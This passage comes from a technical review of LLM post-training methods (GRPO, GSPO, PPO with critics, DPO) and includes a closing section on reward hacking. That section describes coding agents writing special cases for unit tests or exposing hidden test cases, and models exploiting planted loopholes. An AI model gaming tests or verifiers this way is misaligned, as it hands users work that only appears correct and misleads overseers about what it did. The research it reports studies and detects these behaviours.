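where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the response and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. The clipping then keeps or drops the whole response. Because the mean hardly moves, the limits are tiny: 0.0003 downwards and 0.0004 upwards, against 0.2 and 0.27 in the team's GRPO runs.

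If the probability of one token in a correct 1,000-token response doubles and the rest don't change, GRPO stops training on that token but continues training on the other 999. In GSPO, the ratio for the whole response is $2^{1/1000} \approx 1.0007$, which is over the limit, so none of the response is used for training. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it learned faster from the same compute and number of prompts.

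The comparison used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. After each update, about 10% of the experts active for the same response changed, which made token probabilities jump. Unlike GSPO, GRPO converged properly only when the team used Routing Replay, which records the old policy's choice of experts and reuses it when calculating the ratio.

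The published curves therefore support two claims, that GRPO needed Routing Replay on this model and that GSPO learned faster. The evidence for irreversible collapses is the team's description. Such collapses are not inevitable, since R1-Zero, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, completed 10,400 updates with GRPO.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* notes that GSPO is biased too, because the geometric mean is not the exact correction. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio obscures credit for individual tokens and that the tight limits can slow learning. The objection about credit seems weak to me, because the ratio measures how much the policy has changed, not whether a token helped. GRPO's token-level ratios therefore don't identify good steps either, and Zheng and colleagues describe a version of GSPO that accepts a different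 advantage for each token.

None of this supports bringing back the critic. PPO uses the same token-level ratio, so if Qwen's diagnosis is right, PPO has the same problem. Zheng and colleagues reject the critic because it is large and hard to make reliable on long responses.

### Z.ai's return to a critic

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, brought the critic back in June 2026 with GLM-5.2. Its announcement, *GLM-5.2*, presents the model as built for engineering work that can take an agent many hours. DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that earlier GLM models learned with GRPO. For GLM-5.2, the attempts were so long that the team split them into pieces. It could not easily average these pieces, so it switched to PPO with a critic.

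Compaction splits an attempt into separate pieces of training text. When the record of an agent's work outgrows the context window, the system replaces older parts with a summary and the agent continues from there. One attempt can then produce two pieces and another six, each with its own starting point and length.

Suppose a successful attempt at a task is split into two pieces and a failed one into six. Dr. GRPO gives the first attempt an advantage of +0.5 and the second −0.5. If every piece counts as a separate example, the totals are +1 and −3, so the update is mostly penalty. Averaging the reward over pieces instead of over attempts restores the balance, but it compares pieces that start halfway through a project with pieces that start from nothing. A developer could keep group comparison by weighting the pieces so that each attempt counts once, but every piece of an attempt would then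 share one advantage. A critic avoids the problem because it predicts from whatever text a piece starts with.

Hou and colleagues state that Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2. The two lead authors worked on the project as interns at the company. Describing the training method as "PPO" is therefore imprecise, because SAO replaces PPO's clipping with its own. SAO also avoids waiting for the slowest attempt in a group. Their published comparisons with GRPO used a 30-billion-parameter model, while GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. They warn that the results may not carry over to smaller models, shorter rollouts or tasks with frequent rewards.

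Z.ai kept the method for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes the model's training as a scaled-up version of the same method, including single rollouts and compacted segments. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, does not name the algorithm, but it attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

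Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 62.0 for GLM-5.1 and 81.0 for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents that work in a Linux terminal. These scores can't show how much of the 19-point gain came from the critic, because Z.ai also extended the context window to a million tokens, changed the architecture, and trained on more long coding tasks.

GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, up from 46.2 for GLM-5.2, with the same base model and apparently the same reinforcement learning method. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as attributing the gain to more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. The gain is not directly comparable with the one on Terminal-Bench, which is a different test, but it shows that more training can add about 20 points without a change of baseline.

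A successful large run shows that a method can work at that scale with that team's engineering. R1-Zero shows this for GRPO, and GLM-5.2 shows it for a critic with one rollout per task. Neither result shows how much worse the other method would have done. A laboratory's reasons for changing methods are more informative than its scores, because a laboratory that has run GRPO for several generations knows where it became awkward. Z.ai's reason applies to agents whose attempts span several context windows, so it is not a reason to switch when training a model on short mathematics problems.

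### Methods in current use

GLM-5.2 did not start a general return to critics. These are the methods that several laboratories have described for their own models:

| Laboratory | Model | Method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 (2026) | GRPO, then distillation | group mean |
| Qwen | Qwen3 (2025) | GSPO | group mean |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025) | its own regression loss | mean reward for the prompt |
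| MiniMax | M1 (2025) | CISPO | group mean |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (2026) | SAO | critic |
| Tencent | T1 (2026) | PPO with one rollout per task | critic |

The entries for Qwen, Moonshot and MiniMax date from 2025, and these laboratories may train their newest models differently.

DeepSeek still uses GRPO, but no longer as the last step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding or agent tasks, first on good examples and then with GRPO. DeepSeek then distills the specialists into a single model. That model writes its own responses, and the loss pulls its token probabilities towards the specialists'. This provides a signal at every token, which is part of a critic's purpose, without training a critic. The quality of the final model therefore depends on the distillation as well as on GRPO.

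Moonshot uses a squared-error loss, which looks different from a policy gradient. The loss is smallest when a constant times the log ratio of the new policy to the old one equals the response's reward minus the mean reward for that prompt. Responses that score above the mean become more likely, and the others become less likely. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a close variant converges to a nearly optimal policy under its assumptions. The proof requires regularly replacing the reference policy with the current one, as Moonshot does. It covers plain gradient descent, not Muon, the optimiser Moonshot used for K2, and it calculates the baseline from separate responses.

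Lambert points out that clipping can exclude rare but important tokens from the update, such as the start of a key reasoning step. To avoid this, MiniMax's CISPO method caps the importance ratio but still lets every token contribute.

The leading American laboratories publish much less. OpenAI described InstructGPT's PPO set-up in detail in 2022, including the size of the critic. The reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now release with their flagship models mostly cover capabilities and safety tests, and generally don't specify the baseline, the group size, or whether training used a critic. Any count of which method is most popular therefore leaves out the developers of the strongest models, and the wide use of GRPO among open-weight laboratories is weak evidence of which method those developers use.

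### Sorting the instabilities by cause

Developers often describe PPO or GRPO as unstable without separating the parts of the system that can fail. The reported failures fall into five groups:

| Cause | Reported problem | Reported remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | biased predictions shorten responses; critic gradients become very large | value pretraining, λ = 1, frozen attention layers |
| Clipping | useful tokens lose their gradient, or harmful ones keep too much weight | wider limits, CISPO, limits on both sides |
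| Stale data | the policy changes between generation and update | single rollouts, stricter clipping |
| Numerical mismatch | training and generation software disagree about probabilities | recalculated probabilities, closer agreement between systems |
| Expert routing | an update changes which experts a token uses | Routing Replay, GSPO |

Only the first cause requires a critic. The other four affect the importance ratio, which PPO and GRPO share.

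Clipping can be too strict or too loose. DeepSeek's researchers found that low limits cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while high ones could make training unstable. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, they set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which allows ratios from −9 to 11. A ratio is never negative, so the lower limit had no effect, and the upper one applied only after a token had become 11 times as likely. PPO's one-sided rule can also leave large updates unclipped. If a token has a negative advantage but its probability has risen tenfold since generation, PPO and GRPO multiply its gradient by 10, and this multiplier has no upper limit. SAO ignores such tokens.

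Stale data and numerical mismatch are easy to confuse because both show up in the same ratio. If $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability that the generation software recorded, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{gen}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}$$

The first factor measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the response. The second would be 1 if the two programs agreed. If one program gives a rare token a probability of 0.010 and the other gives it 0.012 with the same weights, the second factor is 1.2, which reaches the usual clipping limit before any training has happened.

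Many developers recalculate the old probabilities with the training software. This removes the second factor from the ratio, but the response was still sampled from a slightly different distribution. SAO uses the recorded probabilities directly, so its limits apply to both factors together. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai reduced the mismatch between the two systems. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* reports that their log probabilities agreed to about $10^{-7}$. Over a million tokens, errors of that size add up to at most about 0.1.

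A critic doesn't prevent these failures. In Hou and colleagues' asynchronous experiments, VAPO, which has a critic, collapsed, and so did GRPO. VAPO's clipping had excluded almost no tokens before the collapse, and SAO's stricter clipping was enough to stabilise GRPO.

GRPO's crashes in the *Turn-PPO* experiments are harder to attribute to one cause, because either a noisy group baseline or too high a learning rate could explain them.

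## What preference-based methods remove and how they compare with PPO

PPO and GRPO use different baselines, but in both, the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model or verifier scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the critic, the new responses and the scorer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to learn from human preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO trains on a fixed dataset in which each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

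### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the objective that PPO usually maximises when it learns from human feedback, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The policy that maximises this has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

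The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e \approx 2.7$ times what it is under the reference model.

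The formula is useless for generating text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The standard model of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, says that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Reward models rest on the same assumption. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains, with the trained policy in place of $\pi^*$, is the response's implicit reward:

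$$h(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The DPO loss is the negative log of the probability that these implicit rewards give to the labeler's choice:

$$-\log \sigma\left(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\right)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has reached these values for one pair:

| Response | Log probability, reference | Log probability, policy | Log ratio | Implicit reward |
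|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −38 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.5, so the policy predicts the labeler's choice with probability $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The next gradient step pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred response with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-0.5) = 0.038$ and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one with the same weight. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The weight was 0.05 at the start, and it would be 0.062 for a pair ranked wrongly by 0.5.

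The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If they were −5 and −10 instead of +2 and −3, the loss would be the same, although the preferred response would be about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. In practice, the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain this by showing that the log ratio, averaged over the reference model's own responses, equals $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses lose probability.

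The loss does not control where that probability goes. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an extreme case. A reference model picks one of two responses with equal probability and never writes a third. The only training pair prefers the first to the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. PPO could not settle on this policy, because it samples from the policy during training and the KL penalty on the third response would be infinite. Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so the practical problem is milder. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated such responses too, but the KL penalty kept PPO away from them.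 This protection comes from sampling the current policy and does not require a critic.

### Three components removed at once

DPO needs much less memory than PPO. In the earlier example with 7-billion-parameter models, PPO needed about 252 gigabytes, while DPO needs about 126 because it uses only the policy and the frozen reference model. If the training code calculates the reference model's log probabilities in advance, only the policy has to stay in memory. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the memory saving as DPO's first advantage and not having to generate text during training as its second.

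| Method | Critic | Reward model or verifier during training | New responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO, RLOO | no | yes | yes |
| Online DPO | no | yes | yes |
| DPO on fixed pairs | no | no | no |

A gap between PPO and ordinary DPO can therefore come from the critic, the scorer, the sampling or the loss, so it does not measure what the critic contributes. Online DPO makes it possible to separate these causes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop. The current policy generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, the best and worst responses become a pair for a DPO step, and the loop repeats with the updated policy. Iterative DPO does the same in a few large rounds.

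Online DPO is closely related to GRPO. If one of two responses is correct, Dr. GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of +0.5 and the other −0.5. At the start of training, online DPO gives them weights of $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$, which are the same values multiplied by $\beta$. The main difference is that DPO's weights shrink later in training, once the policy separates the two responses by a wide margin. If a prompt's responses all succeed or all fail, online DPO has no pair to train on, just as GRPO's advantages are all zero.

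### Log ratios as token-level credit

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one action, but the log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues showed what each token's share means for the optimal policy:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

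The right-hand side has the same form as the critic's one-step error, except that $V^*$ is the value under the optimal policy, with the KL penalty included. In the three-step response that failed, the reference model's true chance of success might have been 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the second. With a 0-or-1 reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would then make the first step 1.6 times as likely as the reference model does (0.8/0.5) and the second a quarter as likely (0.2/0.8). A perfectly trained DPO policy would therefore reflect the value of each step without a critic.

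There is little evidence that real DPO models do this. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, then took a correct summary about a job offer and introduced two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The model's token log ratios changed mainly at the two errors. This qualitative result comes from selected examples and doesn't measure how often the log ratios reveal a mistake in a long proof.

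There are also reasons to expect less than the equation promises. Any policy is optimal for some reward function, so its log ratios are always correct credit for *some* reward. Whether that is the reward people had in mind depends on the training pairs. And the loss on a pair contains only the totals. Moving credit from one token of a response to another leaves the loss unchanged, so the policy has to work out which tokens matter by comparing many pairs. DPO multiplies every token in a response by the same number, as GRPO does, and its own token log ratios have no effect on those weights. (If the two responses share an opening, the pushes on it cancel exactly.)

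*Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward and found that the ranking moved closer to its final form during training, but that the top fifth of tokens overlapped only partly with the final top fifth. In a separate run that learned explicit credit weights for tokens, the early and final top fifths overlapped by 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance. A developer who wants token-level credit from DPO would probably have to train for it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers token-level variants such as TDPO, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that turn the implicit reward into a token-level signal for reinforcement learning.

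### The early comparisons with PPO

The first results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods with different settings, DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Errors in a reward model can't explain this, so PPO must have optimised the shared objective badly. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%.

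These tasks were short, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the PPO baselines were not always strong. For dialogue, the researchers tried a public PPO model but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had started from to train their DPO model. So they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a stand-in for PPO.

Xu and colleagues argued that PPO had lost because of poor settings. In four runs, all with a critic, they trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on the APPS programming problems. With a batch size of 64, PPO reduced the share of introductory problems solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

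With these settings, PPO beat DPO on nearly every measure:

| Method | CodeContests, problems solved | HH-RLHF dialogue, reward | SafeRLHF, safe responses | SafeRLHF, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 15.2% | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 22.4% | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 |

DPO's score of zero on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, seems to reflect a collapse in training. The model trained on preference pairs made from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, and after one pass through them it wrote meaningless code. DPO can therefore fail badly when it trains on programs the model did not write, but the size of the gap between its score and PPO's is of little use for comparing the two methods.

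A related safety experiment is more informative about the cause. Only 55.4% of responses were safe when DPO started from a model that had not been trained on the dataset's responses. Fine-tuning on the safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and several rounds of DPO on the model's own responses raised it to 99.9%. Training on the model's own responses therefore closed the safety gap with PPO without a critic, but it did not close the helpfulness gap. Xu and colleagues did not test a critic-free method such as RLOO, which might have shown why.

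For *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers mostly at the Allen Institute for AI trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with a reward model and PPO. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points across a broad set of benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

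PPO's average gain of 2.3 points in safety over DPO comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, the safety difference was less than one point. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the algorithm, with the five DPO models' overall averages ranging from 54.7 to 61.0. In this experiment, the critic, the reward model and fresh sampling together added less than a point to the overall average.

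### What fresh sampling adds

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran the most useful comparison for separating these factors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same prompts and scorers throughout, using a verifier for mathematics and a reward model for chat. They varied how often the model that writes the responses received the latest weights. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model only, online DPO refreshed the weights after every update, and the semi-online version in the table refreshed them after every ten.

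| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline and online DPO use the same loss and scorer, and neither has a critic. Online DPO's lead of 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, therefore comes from training on responses that the current policy wrote. Some of the chat gain may come from reward hacking, since responses grew longer and the reward model favoured length, although AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for length.

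The choice between DPO's loss and GRPO's mattered much less. In mathematics, the two were within about one standard error of each other. In chat, online DPO led in the table, but GRPO led on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4 when the judge was GPT-4o instead of an older GPT-4. Lanchantin and colleagues also added the two losses together, which made no substantial difference. Online DPO training often diverged suddenly until they changed a setting of the Adam optimiser.

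Some comparisons of iterative DPO and GRPO are less careful. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports scores of 40.6 for DPO and 34.8 for GRPO with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but DPO trained on 40,000 problems of mixed difficulty and GRPO on 7,500 easier ones, for a single iteration. The paper warns against reading this as a win for DPO.

DPO can learn from responses generated by an older version of the model. When the generating model received new weights only every 100 updates, DPO scored 58.9 on Math500, as good as fully online training, though the same interval made training unstable in chat. Less frequent weight changes let machines generate responses for many updates in parallel, which helps when generation is slow.

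### Why fresh responses help

The advantage of fresh sampling is harder to explain when the reward model that scores the samples was trained on the same preference pairs, because the samples then add no new information about what people want.

Wider coverage is one possible explanation, since an online run includes many more responses than a fixed dataset. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this explanation at Google DeepMind with IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss and no value function. Online training reached a higher peak than offline training on all four datasets, although they had tuned only the offline runs. They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy offline on this data. It hardly improved on ordinary offline training on three datasets,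 but came close to the online result on the fourth, Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm. So the order usually matters, and a pair is most useful when the policy is still close to the one that generated it.

Offline training still gave low win rates when Tang and colleagues used better data, built from the responses of a fully trained online policy. The starting model would rarely have written such responses, so learning to rank them did little to improve the responses it did write.

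Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give the reward model more of the credit. They prove that DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same solution if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, the results differed when they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from summarisation models, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human labels, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This beat ordinary DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, whatever fraction of the dataset they used.

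Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A separate reward model learns the easier task first and then guides the policy, while DPO has to learn the harder task directly from the pairs. If so, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests supported this. The gain was only about one point for two-word summaries. There was no gain when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one particular reference summary, even though a second pass of ordinary DPO showed that the score could still rise.

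The two explanations are compatible, and one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments supports both. When the original pairs came from the starting model, relabelling that model's responses with a reward model gave no advantage over ordinary DPO. But sampling new responses from the DPO-trained policy improved it further. The reward model was useful there because it could score responses that no labeler had seen.

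This also suggests that online training, which relies on fresh responses, should fail when the reward model does not remain reliable as the policy changes. In *CroCo* (2026), which tunes models across languages, offline DPO on the model's own responses gained about 0.6 points by step 200. Online DPO with the same reward model was noisier and stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. Both changes were small. The paper attributes the online result to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases.

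These experiments all got the benefit of fresh sampling without a critic. Isolating the critic's own effect requires comparing PPO with a critic-free method that uses the same scorer. *AgentArk* (2026), which trains a single model to reproduce the reasoning of several cooperating agents, compares PPO with GRPO using the same frozen process reward model, a network that scores reasoning steps. PPO was ahead in six of eight results, but never by more than 0.7 points. The step scores already indicated which parts of a response were good, so the critic had less to add than it would with an outcome reward.

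With outcome rewards, training with a critic scored at most about 3 points higher in mathematics than training without one in Wei and colleagues' matched runs, while fresh sampling added about 5 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, but fresh sampling probably matters more than the critic for responses written in one go.

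### When preference pairs are enough

Fixed pairs work well for teaching a model how to respond if the pairs are good and resemble what the model already writes. On its best dataset, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that DPO raised the average score from 56.8 to 61.0 and PPO raised it to 62.2. DPO achieved more than three quarters of PPO's gain without generating any text during training. Both methods mostly improved instruction following and truthfulness, and barely changed factual knowledge.

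Preference-based methods are also a reasonable choice when repeating rollouts throughout training is impractical. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO this way to train agents that research questions on the web. It has the starting model attempt each task several times, pairs each of the two best attempts with the two worst, and uses the resulting 21,000 or so pairs for all of the DPO training. The drawback is that the agent never practises on the situations its improved behaviour leads to.

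Developers have little reason to keep training on fixed pairs for mathematics and code, where a verifier can reliably score any number of new responses. Semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO all get most of the benefit of training on new responses, and a developer can choose among them by memory use and stability. But all three need at least two attempts at the same task, so developers still have a reason to use a critic for long agent tasks with a single rollout.

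## Whether dropping the critic changes reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. A coding agent might write special cases for the unit tests, or a chatbot might pad its answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a formal definition in which a reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. Most imperfect rewards are hackable in this sense, so the practical question is whether training produces such a change, and how soon.

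The critic could make no difference to reward hacking, or it could speed it up. With $\lambda = 1$ it only reduces noise, so PPO and RLOO optimise the same faulty reward. But with less noise, the policy could learn an exploit from fewer rollouts. GRPO's normalisation complicates the comparison, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can weaken the effect of an extreme reward or magnify that of a trivial one. Researchers have examined the no-difference argument in theory and simulation, and have tested normalisation on language models, but without a PPO run for comparison. There is only indirect evidence on whether the critic speeds up hacking.

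### Why a better baseline does not correct a faulty reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. They assume that training follows the exact policy gradient, which leaves no noise for a baseline to remove. Hacks can still crowd out correct responses. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The log odds of a hack against a correct response then change at the rate

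$$p(1-p)\left[(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\|\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G\|^2\right]$$

where $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are the gradients of the log probability of writing a correct, a hacked and a rejected response. The first term is positive when an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones. The second is never negative and grows with $q$, so hacking tends to reinforce itself.

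If a prompt has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score, the bracket equals $2q - 1$. So the hack becomes more likely relative to the correct response if it is already the more likely of the two, and less likely otherwise.

In a real model, all prompts share weights, so an exploit learned on one prompt can spread to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares a shared policy with one that has separate parameters for each prompt. With plain gradient descent, the shared policy's hacking rate ranged from 5% to 100% across the conditions tested, and its accuracy from 93% to zero. The policy with separate parameters never hacked more than its base model. Sampled GRPO with groups of eight showed the same switch from suppressing hacks to amplifying them, and so did exact gradients, so hacking here does not depend on a noisy estimator. A KL penalty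 did not solve the problem. In a condition where training was already suppressing hacks, a strong penalty cancelled that benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a correction based only on the training record (the prompts, the responses, the verifier's labels and anything computed from them) cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct responses, because some other pattern of verifier errors would produce the same record. This limit applies to a critic trained on the verifier's rewards, since it is computed from that record too. The critic learns to predict success for both hacks and correct answers, so it cannot distinguish them. The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible pattern of errors, but a heuristic could still catch a familiar exploit.

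The theorem does not cover a critic with outside information, such as the worked solutions that Wei and colleagues gave theirs. With $\lambda = 1$, though, even that critic leaves the average update unchanged. With bootstrapping, a critic that rates a half-finished exploit as a likely failure would make the policy less likely to continue it. This protection probably wouldn't last, because the critic trains on the rewards that exploits earn and would soon rate exploits highly.

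### How quickly an exploit takes hold

Suppose a coding agent with a 10% chance of passing the tests runs a command that reveals the hidden test cases, raising its chance to 95%. With an accurate critic and a low $\lambda$, that command gets an advantage of +0.85 from a single rollout. With RLOO, it gets the same advantage as every other token in the rollout, so the policy needs many more rollouts to learn which part mattered. Good credit assignment therefore helps the policy learn reward hacks as efficiently as legitimate programming skills.

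The policy has to sample an exploit before training can reinforce it, and the choice of baseline has little effect on how long that takes. If one rollout in 10,000 contains the exploit, a run with 128 rollouts per update will take about 78 updates on average to produce the first example, with or without a critic.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted loopholes of varying difficulty. In one set-up, the verifier accepted any negative number. In another, the prompt contained the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. They also rewrote this hint as a small calculation that took one, two or three steps. A 7-billion-parameter model reached nearly full reward within a few updates when the hint was direct. Each extra step delayed the hacking, but the model still reached nearly full reward every time.

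Wang and colleagues used RLOO in their main experiments and, in an appendix, repeated one of them with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. Neither method has a critic, and models learned to hack under both. They don't compare hacking rates between the two because they wanted to test a detector, not rank algorithms.

The detector resembles a Monte Carlo value estimate. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward. A model that uses a leaked answer can get the reward after very little reasoning, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning first. A critic's predictions would be a poor substitute, because an accurate critic predicts a high reward from the first token on any prompt the policy reliably passes, whether or not the policy uses a leaked answer.

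### What normalisation does to an extreme reward

Suppose seven responses in a group of eight get a reward of −1 and one uses an exploit that gets +5. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 1.98. GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of $5.25/1.98 \approx 2.65$. RLOO subtracts the mean of the other seven rewards, which is −1, and gives the exploit an advantage of 6.

GRPO would give the same 2.65 if the exploit were worth far less:

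| Rewards in the group | GRPO, best response | RLOO, best response |
|---|---|---|
| one +5, seven −1 | 2.65 | 6 |
| one +1, seven −1 | 2.65 | 2 |
| one −0.9, seven −1 | 2.65 | 0.1 |

When one response in a group of eight earns a higher reward than seven equal ones, its GRPO advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, whatever the size of the difference. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore limits the influence of an exploit with a huge reward, but it also gives full weight to a difference that hardly matters. An optimiser such as AdamW cancels much of any overall change in scale, so the relative sizes of the advantages across groups matter more than their absolute sizes. With RLOO, the first group has 60 times as much influence on the update as the last, whereas with GRPO the two have equal influence.

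The division's extra weight on rarely solved prompts also matters for reward hacking, because some of these prompts may be so hard that the model can earn a reward only through an exploit.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an exploitable reward

The most direct comparison of hacking rates comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer harmless and risky questions about images, using a deliberately bad reward. It gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question, +1 for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, and it deducted points for length. They then used a much larger model to judge which responses were hacks, such as stock refusals of harmless questions.

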